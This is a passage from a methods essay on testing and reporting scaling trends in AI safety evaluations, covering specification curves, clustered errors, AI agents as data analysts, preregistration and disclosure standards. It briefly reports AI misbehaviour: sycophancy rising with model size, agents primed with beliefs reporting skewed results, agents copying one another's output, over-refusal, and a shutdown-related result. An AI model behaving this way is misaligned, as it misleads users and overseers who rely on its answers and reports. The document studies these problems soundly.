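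Some specifications produce no estimate because the computation fails, and Linde and colleagues want these reported too. The failures may not be random. A logistic regression can fail if the smallest model never gives an unsafe answer, so an analyst who silently drops failed specifications may lose the cases in which small and large models differ most.

### Why counting significant slopes is not a test

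Five of the twelve slopes in the example are significant. If there were no trends and the twelve tests were independent, chance would produce 0.6 significant slopes on average, and five or more about once in 5,000 tries. But the four slopes for each family come from the same four models. If the largest model in family A happens to be unusually sycophantic, all four of its slopes will rise together. In the extreme case, where the four slopes share the same errors, there are only three independent tests.

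The average slope has the same problem. If twelve estimates are independent and each has a standard error of 2, their average has a standard error of 2/√12, or 0.58, and an average of 2 would be highly significant. If the errors within a family have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the average rises to 1.06, and an average of 2 falls just short of significance.

The shuffling test that Simonsohn and colleagues used on the hurricane data allows for this. For a scaling trend, the analyst shuffles the four sizes among the four models in each family, using the same shuffle for every format and metric. This breaks any link between size and sycophancy but keeps the links between specifications. After each shuffle, the analyst recalculates the twelve slopes and summarizes them, then compares the summary from the real data with those from the shuffled data.

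Four sizes have 24 possible orders, so three families have 24³ = 13,824 combinations of orders. If the sizes are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis and each family's results lie exactly on its fitted lines, which is unrealistic, an average slope of 2 or more appears in 893 of these shuffles, or 6.5 percent. The evidence for an overall rise is therefore weak even with perfectly straight lines.

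The result changes if the analyst ignores the signs of the slopes and averages their sizes. Only 8 of the 13,824 shuffles (0.06 percent) then produce an average at least as large as the one from the real data. This is strong evidence that model size is related to sycophancy in some families, but it doesn't imply that sycophancy generally rises with model size. The analyst therefore needs to choose, before seeing the results, a summary that matches the claim.

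The number of models also limits how low the *p*-value can go. In family A, the real order ranks first among the 24 possible orders, so its *p*-value is 1/24, or 4.2 percent, which is the lowest possible. A test that allows for trends in either direction can't go below 8.3 percent. Adding specifications would not lower these limits, but adding a fifth model size would, because it would increase the number of orders to 120.

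### Clustered errors

Standard errors are too small if the analyst treats related answers as independent. Each model in the example gives 5,000 answers per format, but to only 500 questions, and a model that agrees with the user once on a question will probably do so again. With *m* answers per question and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same question, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

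1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With ten answers per question and a ρ of 0.6, the factor is 6.4. For a model that gives sycophantic answers 20 percent of the time, the standard error is then 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if the answers were independent. Even unlimited answers to the same 500 questions would hardly reduce the 1.4-point error. An analyst with a fixed budget should usually add questions before adding answers per question, and collect only as many answers per question as the metrics need.

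The way errors are grouped can decide whether a published result is significant. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, used AI agents to re-analyse ten studies from a management journal. For one study, 95 percent of the valid specifications found an effect in the published direction, but only 3 percent were also significant. The decisive choice was to group errors at the level at which the treatment was assigned, rather than more finely, as the original study had done.

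Grouping answers by question can also narrow an interval when a study compares conditions on the same questions, because each question's difficulty affects both conditions and cancels out. In the scaffolding study, the interval for ReAct's pooled effect was −1.7 to 0.2 points when Gringras treated the two sets of answers as independent. When he resampled whole questions with all their answers, the interval was −1.2 to −0.2 points and no longer included zero.

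The same resampling works for a specification curve. The analyst draws 500 questions at random with replacement, keeps every model's answers to them in both formats, recalculates all twelve slopes, and repeats this a few thousand times. The results give standard errors for the slopes and for the differences between them, but these reflect only random variation in which questions the test contains. If each size in a family is ten times the last, a standard error of 1.4 points per model adds only about 0.6 to the standard error of the slope. Most of the assumed standard error of 2 would have to come from models scattering around the line, which more questions can't reduce.

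### Showing that a trend is negligible

Seven of the twelve slopes are not significant, but this does not show that they are flat. The analyst needs an equivalence test, with a margin fixed in advance, to show that a slope is negligible. In the usual version, the analyst concludes equivalence at the 5 percent level if the slope's whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margin.

Suppose the analyst decides that a slope of less than 2 points in either direction would not matter. With a standard error of 2, the 90 percent interval extends 3.3 points either side of the estimate, so no estimate can pass, even one of zero. The standard error would have to be about 0.7 to give an 80 percent chance of passing when the true slope is zero. That takes more than eight times as much information, and much of it would have to come from additional models.

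The family B slopes of 1 and −1 on open questions are therefore neither significantly different from zero nor statistically equivalent to it, so the study doesn't show whether sycophancy on these questions changes with model size in that family.

### Telling noise from disagreement between specifications

Twelve slopes would differ somewhat even if the analysts' choices had no effect, because each estimate contains noise. Economists call the spread that comes from analysts' choices a nonstandard error, to distinguish it from the standard error, which comes from sampling. Gao and Xiao describe an exercise in which 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses on the same data. The spread between teams was similar in size to the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

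In the example, the variance of the twelve slopes is 188/11, or 17.1. A standard error of 2 corresponds to a variance of 4. Shared errors move related slopes together and don't add to the differences between them, so noise contributes only 4(1 − *r*), where *r* is the average correlation between two specifications' errors. If the correlation is 0.8 within families and zero between them, *r* is 0.22 and noise contributes 3.1. The choices account for the remaining 14.0, which is most of the variance and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.7 points.

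Individual differences need the same check. Families A and C differ by 8 points on average, with a standard error of 2.6, so the gap is very unlikely to be noise. A and B differ by 4 points with the same standard error, so they might have the same true slope. The two metrics differ by only 2 points, but both are computed from the same answers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference within one family is 0.9, so the gap is probably real. An analyst who assumed independence would put that standard error at 2.8 and dismiss the gap as noise.

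The analyst should report the two kinds of uncertainty separately. For family A, the slope ranges from 3 to 9 points depending on format and metric, and each estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points. More questions or models would narrow the margin of error but not the range from 3 to 9, which narrows only if the analyst can give a reason to prefer one format or metric.

### The scaffolding study's two curves

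Gringras preregistered a menu of 29 analytic decisions and planned 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, but ran two smaller sets. The primary curve has 18 specifications that vary three decisions: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat answers the scoring program could not read. An exploratory curve varies nine decisions across five models in 384 specifications. Nine decisions with at least two options each would make 512 or more combinations, so the 384 specifications can't cover every combination.

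The harm from map-reduce, the scaffold that splits questions into parts, was significant in all 18 primary specifications. But these specifications pool different benchmarks and models, which hides exceptions. Map-reduce raised the score on the over-refusal test by 8.4 points, and it raised the overall scores of Llama 4 and Gemini by just under a point. None of the three analyst decisions restored the answer options that map-reduce had removed, so the specification curve could not show how much of the harm came from removing them.

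The results for the multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, are more puzzling. The scaffold lowered safety by 0.8 points in the pooled estimate, but 285 of the 384 exploratory specifications (74.2 percent) showed a significant improvement. Gringras calls the results inconsistent but doesn't list the nine decisions or explain the reversal, so readers have to infer any explanation from the study's other figures.

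Restricting the analysis to five models is not enough to explain it. The scaffold's effects on the six models were +3.8, +0.6, −0.2, −1.3, −3.9 and −3.9 points, and the average stays below zero whichever model is left out. The benchmarks are a more likely cause. The figures below are percentages of safe or correct answers, with changes calculated before rounding.

| | Direct question | Multi-agent | Change |
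|--|--|--|--|
| BBQ, passage contains the answer | 84.9 | 67.9 | −16.9 |
| BBQ, passage does not contain the answer | 96.8 | 98.6 | +1.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5 | 87.6 | +4.1 |
| Sycophancy test | 33.8 | 36.0 | +2.1 |
| All four benchmarks pooled | 75.9 | 75.0 | −0.8 |

BBQ has equal numbers of the two kinds of question, so its overall change is about −7.6 points. Removing BBQ changes the pooled figure from −0.8 to roughly +2.3. The critic apparently makes models more likely to answer that they can't tell, which is correct only when the passage omits the answer. A specification that left out BBQ, or kept only its questions without an answer in the passage, would probably show an improvement. For this to account for all of the 74.2 percent, most of the grid would have to treat BBQ in one of these ways, which is possible but unconfirmed. The study also included questions embedded in long texts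 in a specification curve but not in the main analysis, and the results for those questions may have been different.

If this explanation is right, the 74.2 percent is weak evidence of how likely the scaffold is to improve safety. It mainly reflects how often the grid gave weight to one half of one benchmark. The table is more useful to a developer because it shows on which questions the critic helps and on which it does harm.

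The multi-agent result also shows the weakness of counting significant specifications. When Gringras left out Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate barely moved, from −0.84 to −0.75 points, but the *p*-value rose from 0.017 to 0.086, so the result would no longer count as significant. The pooled effect passed the equivalence test with a margin of 2 points because the loss on BBQ and the gain on TruthfulQA nearly cancelled. When tested on each benchmark separately, the multi-agent scaffold passed on only one of the four, the over-refusal test.

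A specification curve can't reveal an error that all its specifications share. For example, a curve did not reveal the scoring fault that counted the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. In another side experiment, the program that loaded the BBQ questions left out the answer options, so models running in three commercial agent frameworks never chose "unknown", and bias appeared to increase dramatically. Gringras found both faults by reading the prompts and answers. An analyst should read a sample of prompts and answers from each end of a curve before interpreting it.

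### AI agents as analysts

AI agents can now plan an analysis, write the code, run it and report a conclusion, so an analyst can get hundreds of independent attempts at the same question. Three studies from 2026 tested this approach. None concerned AI safety, but the agents had to make the same kinds of decisions about measures, exclusions and models.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran the largest study, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They gave three data sets to agents built on four language models. The data sets covered football referees' red cards, the effect of AI assistance on programming time, and television news and political views. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made the other decisions itself. On the television data, the estimates ranged from negative to positive, even though the agents were all estimating the same quantity.

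The instructions also told each agent what attitude to take, from regarding the hypothesis as implausible to searching for support. On the television data, the share of agents that found the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher under the most eager instructions than under the most sceptical. On the programming data, it was 66 points higher. The choice of language model also made a difference on two of the three data sets.

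A second AI checked every run for invented results, wrong target quantities and similar faults, and passed 3,303 of 4,946, or 67 percent. It rejected more than half of the runs from agents told to seek confirmation and 21 to 23 percent of the rest. Among the runs that passed, the conclusions still varied with the instructions and the model. The checker was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, and its own runs were rejected least often. That may reflect better work or a bias toward its own style.

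Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, steered agents more subtly. They gave each agent a one-paragraph belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told it to analyse the data rigorously, but did not tell it to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. On all four questions tested, agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. About 40 percent of the agents' gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

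The two studies seem to disagree about whether a belief alone is enough to change an agent's results, since Bertran and colleagues found only a modest difference between agents told that a hypothesis was plausible and those told that it was implausible. The ten rounds may explain this, because an agent that runs fewer analyses has fewer opportunities for its belief to affect its choices. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, then widened again when they chose which result to report. For example, when two agents saw similar negative estimates, one took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other blamed differences between countries and added controls.

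Methodological review removed little of this divergence. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86 percent), at similar rates for both sides. Human experts checked 40 of them, and a majority of the experts passed 31. The experts often disagreed, so a pass does not mean an analysis was clearly sound. They also saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, not the 99 others the agent did not choose, so they could judge whether the method was acceptable but not whether the agent picked it for its result.

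Agents disagree even when they aren't assigned beliefs. Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trading in an American share fund. When the agents tested whether trading volume had grown, the choice between counting shares and counting dollars explained 95 percent of the variation in their answers. Different versions of Claude consistently favoured different measures. Written reviews by other AIs barely changed the spread of answers. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports greatly reduced it, but largely because the agents copied those reports, so the resulting agreement adds no evidence.

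The agents also tried a narrower range of methods than human researchers had, so the number of agents that reach a conclusion is a poor measure of its robustness. If 90 of 100 agents analysing the sycophancy example used multiple choice with the thresholded metric because that combination is common in published work, at least 90 would report a positive slope in every family, and few would report any of the other nine slopes in the table.

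The same limitation affects the m-value, which Miao and colleagues propose for detecting selective reporting. It is the probability that an analysis drawn from the plausible ones would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. They estimate it by having agents sample the plausible analyses. When they applied it to the immigration study by human researchers, 13.5 percent of the researchers' analyses fell in the most extreme 5 percent of the range estimated from the agents. This could mean that some researchers selected striking results, or that the agents explored too narrow a range and made ordinary human choices look extreme.

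Gao and Xiao avoid sampling by dividing the work among four agents. One lists the possible choices in a published study, a second rejects invalid ones before any estimates exist, a third runs everything that remains, and a fourth checks the work. In eight of the ten management studies, more than 70 percent of valid specifications kept the direction of the main result, but more than half also kept it significant in only two. Gao and Xiao estimate the cost at tens of dollars per study. Someone testing a scaling trend could divide the work the same way, provided that the agents listing and screening the choices can't see the slopes. The agents also need to be isolated from one another, because in trial runs without isolation some found and copied other agents' output.

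## What to report so that others can trust the trend

An analyst who has run every specification knows how much the trend depends on each choice, but readers know only what the analyst publishes. Some disclosures take only a sentence, while others require a second round of testing. The evidence for making them is mostly published cases in which omitting a detail hid a problem or reporting one exposed it.

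### Eight practices in order of value for cost

The easiest practice is to state the target quantity and the tested range of scale in the claim itself, so that readers don't extend the result to behaviours or model sizes that nobody tested. Leaving out the largest PaLM model would have changed the label on three of six inverse-scaling tasks, so the choice of range can change a trend's apparent direction.

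Exact model versions and full prompts can go in an appendix, but without them two analysts may test different things under the same name. Developers can update a commercial model without renaming it, and companies that host open models may run compressed copies that behave differently. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore tells evaluators to record who served the model as well as its version, its settings and the code that ran the test. Gringras discarded 2,000 answers that had come from the wrong Gemini model, a mistake readers could not catch if a paper identified the model only as "Gemini".

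Keeping a list of every model and prompt tried takes little effort if the analyst does it from the start, and readers can use the list to spot selective reporting. Gema and colleagues disclosed all 15 of their sets of safety questions, so readers can see that the striking result about shutdown was the clearest of many.

Item-level results, meaning the verdict on every answer and the answer itself where that is safe, let others recompute the trend under different choices. Beyer and colleagues had to recover one set of scores by counting pixels on a graph because the numbers had not been published. At a kilobyte each, the 120,000 answers in the earlier sycophancy example would take up about 120 megabytes. Item-level results can also help show whether a difference between two models is real. Suppose the models get 83 and 87 percent of the same 400 questions right. The percentages alone give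 a *p*-value of about 0.11 for the difference. If exactly one model was right on 24 of the questions, and the higher-scoring model was right on 20 of those, the *p*-value is 0.0015. If there were 100 such questions, split 58 to 42, it is 0.13.

In a February 2026 report, AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST fitted explicit statistical models to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. It found that these statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Outsiders can fit such models only if they have the item-level results.

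Reporting a separate slope for each model family requires no new data and keeps readers from mistaking a difference between developers for an effect of size. Readers might have made that mistake if someone had pooled Anthropic's base models, which grew more sycophantic with size, with OpenAI's, which hardly did.

Reporting results with at least two metrics and two scorers guards against mistaking an effect of the scoring for a real trend. The second metric can usually be computed from existing verdicts, while the second scorer needs new verdicts and some human labels. The choice of scorer can matter a lot. For example, most of the gap that an automated judge found between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disappeared under human review.

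A specification curve prevents an analyst from presenting one favourable analysis as the only one, provided readers can see the choices behind each estimate. Gringras did not list the nine decisions behind his exploratory curve, so readers cannot tell why it contradicts his pooled result for the multi-agent scaffold. Once the analyses have run, publishing a table with one row per specification and a list of the excluded combinations, with reasons, takes almost no extra work.

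Predicting the result for a model that nobody has tested takes the longest of these practices to become useful, because the analyst has to wait for the model. It guards against choices that fit only the existing results. The prediction is informative only if some plausible results would contradict it. Suppose four models, each ten times the size of the last, give sycophantic answers about 10, 14, 18 and 22 percent of the time, and that results typically fall about 1 point from the fitted line. The line predicts 26 percent for a model ten times larger, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 33 percent. A result of 22 percent would suggest that the rise had stopped, but it would still count as a success because it falls within the interval. The analyst should therefore publish the interval with the prediction and say which rival explanations it can exclude.

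### Vaccaro's preregistration template

A report written after the results are known depends on the analyst's memory and honesty. Vaccaro's template asks for much of the same information before data collection begins. The table lists the template's main fields, with invented entries for a study of sycophancy.

| Field | What the researcher writes down | Example entry |
|--|--|--|
| Models and settings | Exact versions, access dates, sampling settings, token limits and retries | Four dated assistant models from one developer, 500 tokens per answer, two retries |
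| Prompts | The full text, including system messages and worked examples | Twelve templates, word for word |
| Pilot history | Prompts and models tried during development, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis | 15 wordings tried on two models, three dropped for unreadable answers |
| Confirmatory and exploratory analyses | Which analyses test the hypothesis, with the main outcome, statistical test and decision rule | The claim passes if the whole 95 percent interval for the slope is above 2 points |
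| Scoring and exclusions | The judge's version and instructions, and the treatment of refusals, malformed answers and disagreements between judges | Refusals count as not sycophantic |
| Robustness | Every variant to be run, and how to combine the results | All 12 specifications reported, with a median for each family |
| Staged decisions | Rules for changing the design after a first stage | If the smallest model accepts over 90 percent of falsehoods without comment, switch to the easier questions |
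| Sharing | Where to find the raw answers, data and code | A public archive, with complete logs |
| Attestation | Confirmation that data collection has not begun | Signed and dated |

A researcher studying a scaling trend should also register the target quantity, the scale axis, the curve to be fitted and any threshold.

The pilot history is the clearest difference between this template and an ordinary methods section. Vaccaro does not regard trying 15 wordings as misconduct, since developing a prompt is often a legitimate part of designing an experiment. But readers need to know about the other wordings, because the registered wording may be the one that produced the expected pattern.

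Suppose the 15 wordings all have a true slope of 2 points, and the pilot estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. The steepest estimate will be about 5.5 on average. If the variation came from the particular questions in the pilot, testing the chosen wording on new questions will bring the estimate back towards 2. The International Network recommends splitting the questions in this way, with roughly 70 to 80 percent for tuning prompts and the rest for the final result. But if the wordings have different true slopes, the steepest one will remain steep on new questions, and the registered study will be right about that wording but misleading about the others. Registering all the equally good wordings, or a random sample of them, avoids this problem.

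### Whether preregistration suits a field where models change monthly

Gringras calls preregistration virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. In 2023 the economist John Horton and colleagues questioned the benefit of preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make a selective search easier, and points to literature reviews, which researchers can also redo at almost no cost. Registries for such reviews now have wide support because review authors have so much freedom over what to include.

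This reply shows why a commitment is needed, but not how anyone could enforce it. A researcher can run the whole experiment in an afternoon, then register the version that worked. Vaccaro answers that the pilot history and shared logs make such deception riskier. Filling in the form will benefit an honest researcher, but readers cannot verify that it was filled in honestly.

The rapid release of new models partly solves this problem. If outside researchers register a plan in March and apply it to a model released in April, the dates show that they could not have tuned the plan to that model, unless they had early access. A registration can also give a rule for choosing models, such as "every assistant model this developer releases before 1 July", so that it doesn't go out of date when a new version appears. Vaccaro's staged designs allow other changes if the researcher sets the rules for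 them in advance.

Researchers who preregister can still explore if they label the results as exploratory, and they can register an estimate or a forecast instead of a significance test. This addresses some researchers' worry that preregistration would discourage chance discoveries or force everyone to test null hypotheses. A better objection is that any single registered specification is arbitrary. Vaccaro responds by proposing that researchers register the multiverse, including its set of models and prompts and the method for combining their results. Open code alone is not enough, because it lets others repeat the reported analysis but does not show which analyses the researcher tried and abandoned.

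Preregistration has drawbacks even when everyone is honest. Planning takes time, and researchers may have to report analyses that they later consider inferior. They can depart from the plan if they say so and explain why. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies in psychology report smaller effects and more null results than others. Preregistration may explain this difference by reducing selective reporting, but researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

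In his own study, Gringras registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, then discovered that they tested factual knowledge about AI and had no safety content. He added a real sycophancy test in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control. Registering the plan did not prevent the mistake, but it left a public record of the substitution. The record also shows that he ran far fewer specifications than he had planned.

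### What official and professional guidance asked for in late 2026

NIST released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as voluntary and preliminary. As of early December, NIST's recent announcements did not include a final version.

NIST's initial public draft of AI 800-2 discusses sensitivity analyses and warns that prompt format can cause variation that the statistical analysis does not capture. It also suggests that evaluators consider reporting item-level results, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to go further and have evaluators report how scores change when they reword the prompts or alter the test environment. In the Princeton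 researchers' tests of 14 models, accuracy had risen steadily since early 2024, but reliability, which includes giving consistent results under such changes, had improved only slightly.

The International Network's guidance, published in July 2026, tells evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, keep full logs and check LLM judges against human verdicts on a representative sample. It suggests multiple judges or scoring rubrics as an option. It defines preregistration as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report before the evaluator gets access to the model, and calls this best practice.

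The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more force, because developers who sign it use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer could hardly claim internal validity for a trend that reverses under an equally good prompt, so a regulator could reasonably ask the developer to check for such reversals. But these requirements do not specify how many alternatives the developer must test.

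The most detailed reporting standard covers tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Several match the practices above. A developer should:

- identify the exact model versions tested, and say how they differ from the released one;
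- report results under major alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or say that it ran none;
- state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered this beforehand;
- predict how performance may improve over the next three to six months, and when a model in the same family might cross an important threshold.

The second criterion comes closest to requiring robustness, but a developer can get full credit by explaining why it ran no alternatives. McCaslin and colleagues also say that changes in how the model's answers are sampled do not usually count as alternatives. The standard assesses how well a developer reports its tests, not the quality of the tests themselves.

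Machine-learning researchers already use reproducibility checklists, but a reproducible result can still come from a selective search. Vaccaro recommends that conferences and journals ask authors whether they preregistered their experiments on AI agents and, if not, why. Reviewers would also ask how many configurations the authors tried and whether they chose the robustness checks after seeing the results.

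None of this guidance requires developers to show that a trend holds across a defined set of analyst choices. It is mostly about what models can do, while most claims about sycophancy, bias or deception are about what models tend to do. The International Network explicitly excludes tests of such tendencies. Evaluators of sycophancy can use the rules on logs, versions and judges, but have to look elsewhere for advice on choosing equivalent prompts or pooling model families.

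### When a laboratory keeps sizes, compute and prompts secret

The companies with the most data on scaling often have commercial or security reasons to withhold it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the STREAM criteria. None gave an example question, full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specific results that would have falsified its conclusions. Some other gaps would have been easy to fill. All three reports used a version of the same virology test, but only Google's gave confidence intervals, and it left out the human scores that the other two included.

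The virology test also shows how much one unreported question format can matter. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent when they had to pick the single correct answer. When the test's creators later asked for every correct answer, which is harder, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. The two versions used slightly different questions, so format may not explain the whole difference. Still, readers of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress on a dangerous capability, while the harder format showed a 9-point gain.

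A laboratory can report a slope without revealing the size of any model by setting its smallest model to 1 and giving the others as multiples of it. This multiplies every size *N* by the same secret constant *c*. Since log₁₀(*cN*) = log₁₀ *c* + log₁₀ *N*, every point moves sideways by the same distance and the slope does not change. The laboratory can express a threshold in the same way, for example as 30 times the compute of the current model. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4 when it gave the compute of smaller models as a fraction of an undisclosed total. If the ratios are too sensitive, the laboratory can report only the order of the models by size, which supports a claim about direction but not about slope.

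A laboratory can keep its questions secret and still let others check its statistics. It can number the questions and publish each model's result on each one without the text. Outsiders could then recompute the slopes, allow for related answers and see whether a few questions drive the trend. The laboratory can also label its prompts 1 to 12, publish the slope under each and say how many others it tried. To show that it did not change the prompts later, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them before testing, which is a short code calculated from the text that would change if a single word were altered. An auditor who later sees the prompts can confirm that they match the fingerprint.

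When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show them to an independent third party, such as a government safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), distinguishes what evaluators should give to the public, to trusted bodies and to the developer. It recommends withholding dangerous material, methods for defeating safeguards and enough test questions to keep future models from training on them. It also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, which matters most when readers have to rely on the evaluator's word.

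An outside evaluator without special access can ask every released model new questions, reword the prompts and change the scorer to see whether the published ranking holds. The International Network suggests first comparing a small run with the developer's scores, since a large difference may mean the evaluator is testing a degraded copy. If the model sizes are undisclosed, this evaluator can check the trend only across products or release dates. With confidential access, the evaluator can also confirm the size ratios, inspect unreleased models and recalculate the slopes from the original logs. The developer may still have run tests it never mentioned, so the evaluator should ask for complete testing records, not only the files behind the published graph.

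### A reviewer's checklist

| Question for the authors | Ask for a revision if |
|--|--|
| What exactly does the claim cover? | It omits the behaviour, the models, the scale axis or the tested range |
| Which models did they test? | Versions are missing, or a slope rests on two sizes |
| What else did they try? | They do not say how many prompts, models and metrics they tried |
| Does a new template affect small and large models equally? | They used one template, or checked others on one size only |
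| How often does the scorer err at each size? | They give only its average accuracy |
| Does a sudden jump remain under a continuous metric? | They show only a thresholded score, or do not mark the level of guessing |
| Does the direction hold without the smallest or largest model? | One model determines the direction and the claim does not say so |
| Does the trend hold within each family? | They show only a pooled line |
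| Do other curves that fit equally well give the same forecast? | They extend a single curve beyond the data |
| What does the uncertainty include? | They treat repeated answers as independent, or ignore how few models there are |
| Is a flat trend really flat? | They rely on a non-significant slope without an equivalence test |
| Which specifications did they run and reject? | They give the share that agree but not the choices behind them |
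| Can an outsider recompute the slope? | They release neither item-level results nor a third party's confirmation |
| What result from the next model would count against the claim? | No plausible result would |

### Rewriting an overstated claim

Suppose the authors of the earlier twelve-specification example had written that "larger models are less safe", and that each model was ten times the size of the one before it. Their evidence could support this instead:

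"We tested four assistant models from developer A, spanning a thousandfold range of parameters, on 500 factual questions. Agreement with users' mistaken beliefs rose by 3 to 9 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, depending on the answer format and metric. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points. The change ranged from −1 to 5 points in family B and from −5 to 1 in family C, so these results do not show a general effect of size."

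The new version replaces "less safe" with the one behaviour the authors measured, and "larger models" with the models they tested. It uses "rose with" because one training run per size cannot show that size itself caused the rise. To claim that, the authors would need models that differed only in size, with several training runs at each size.
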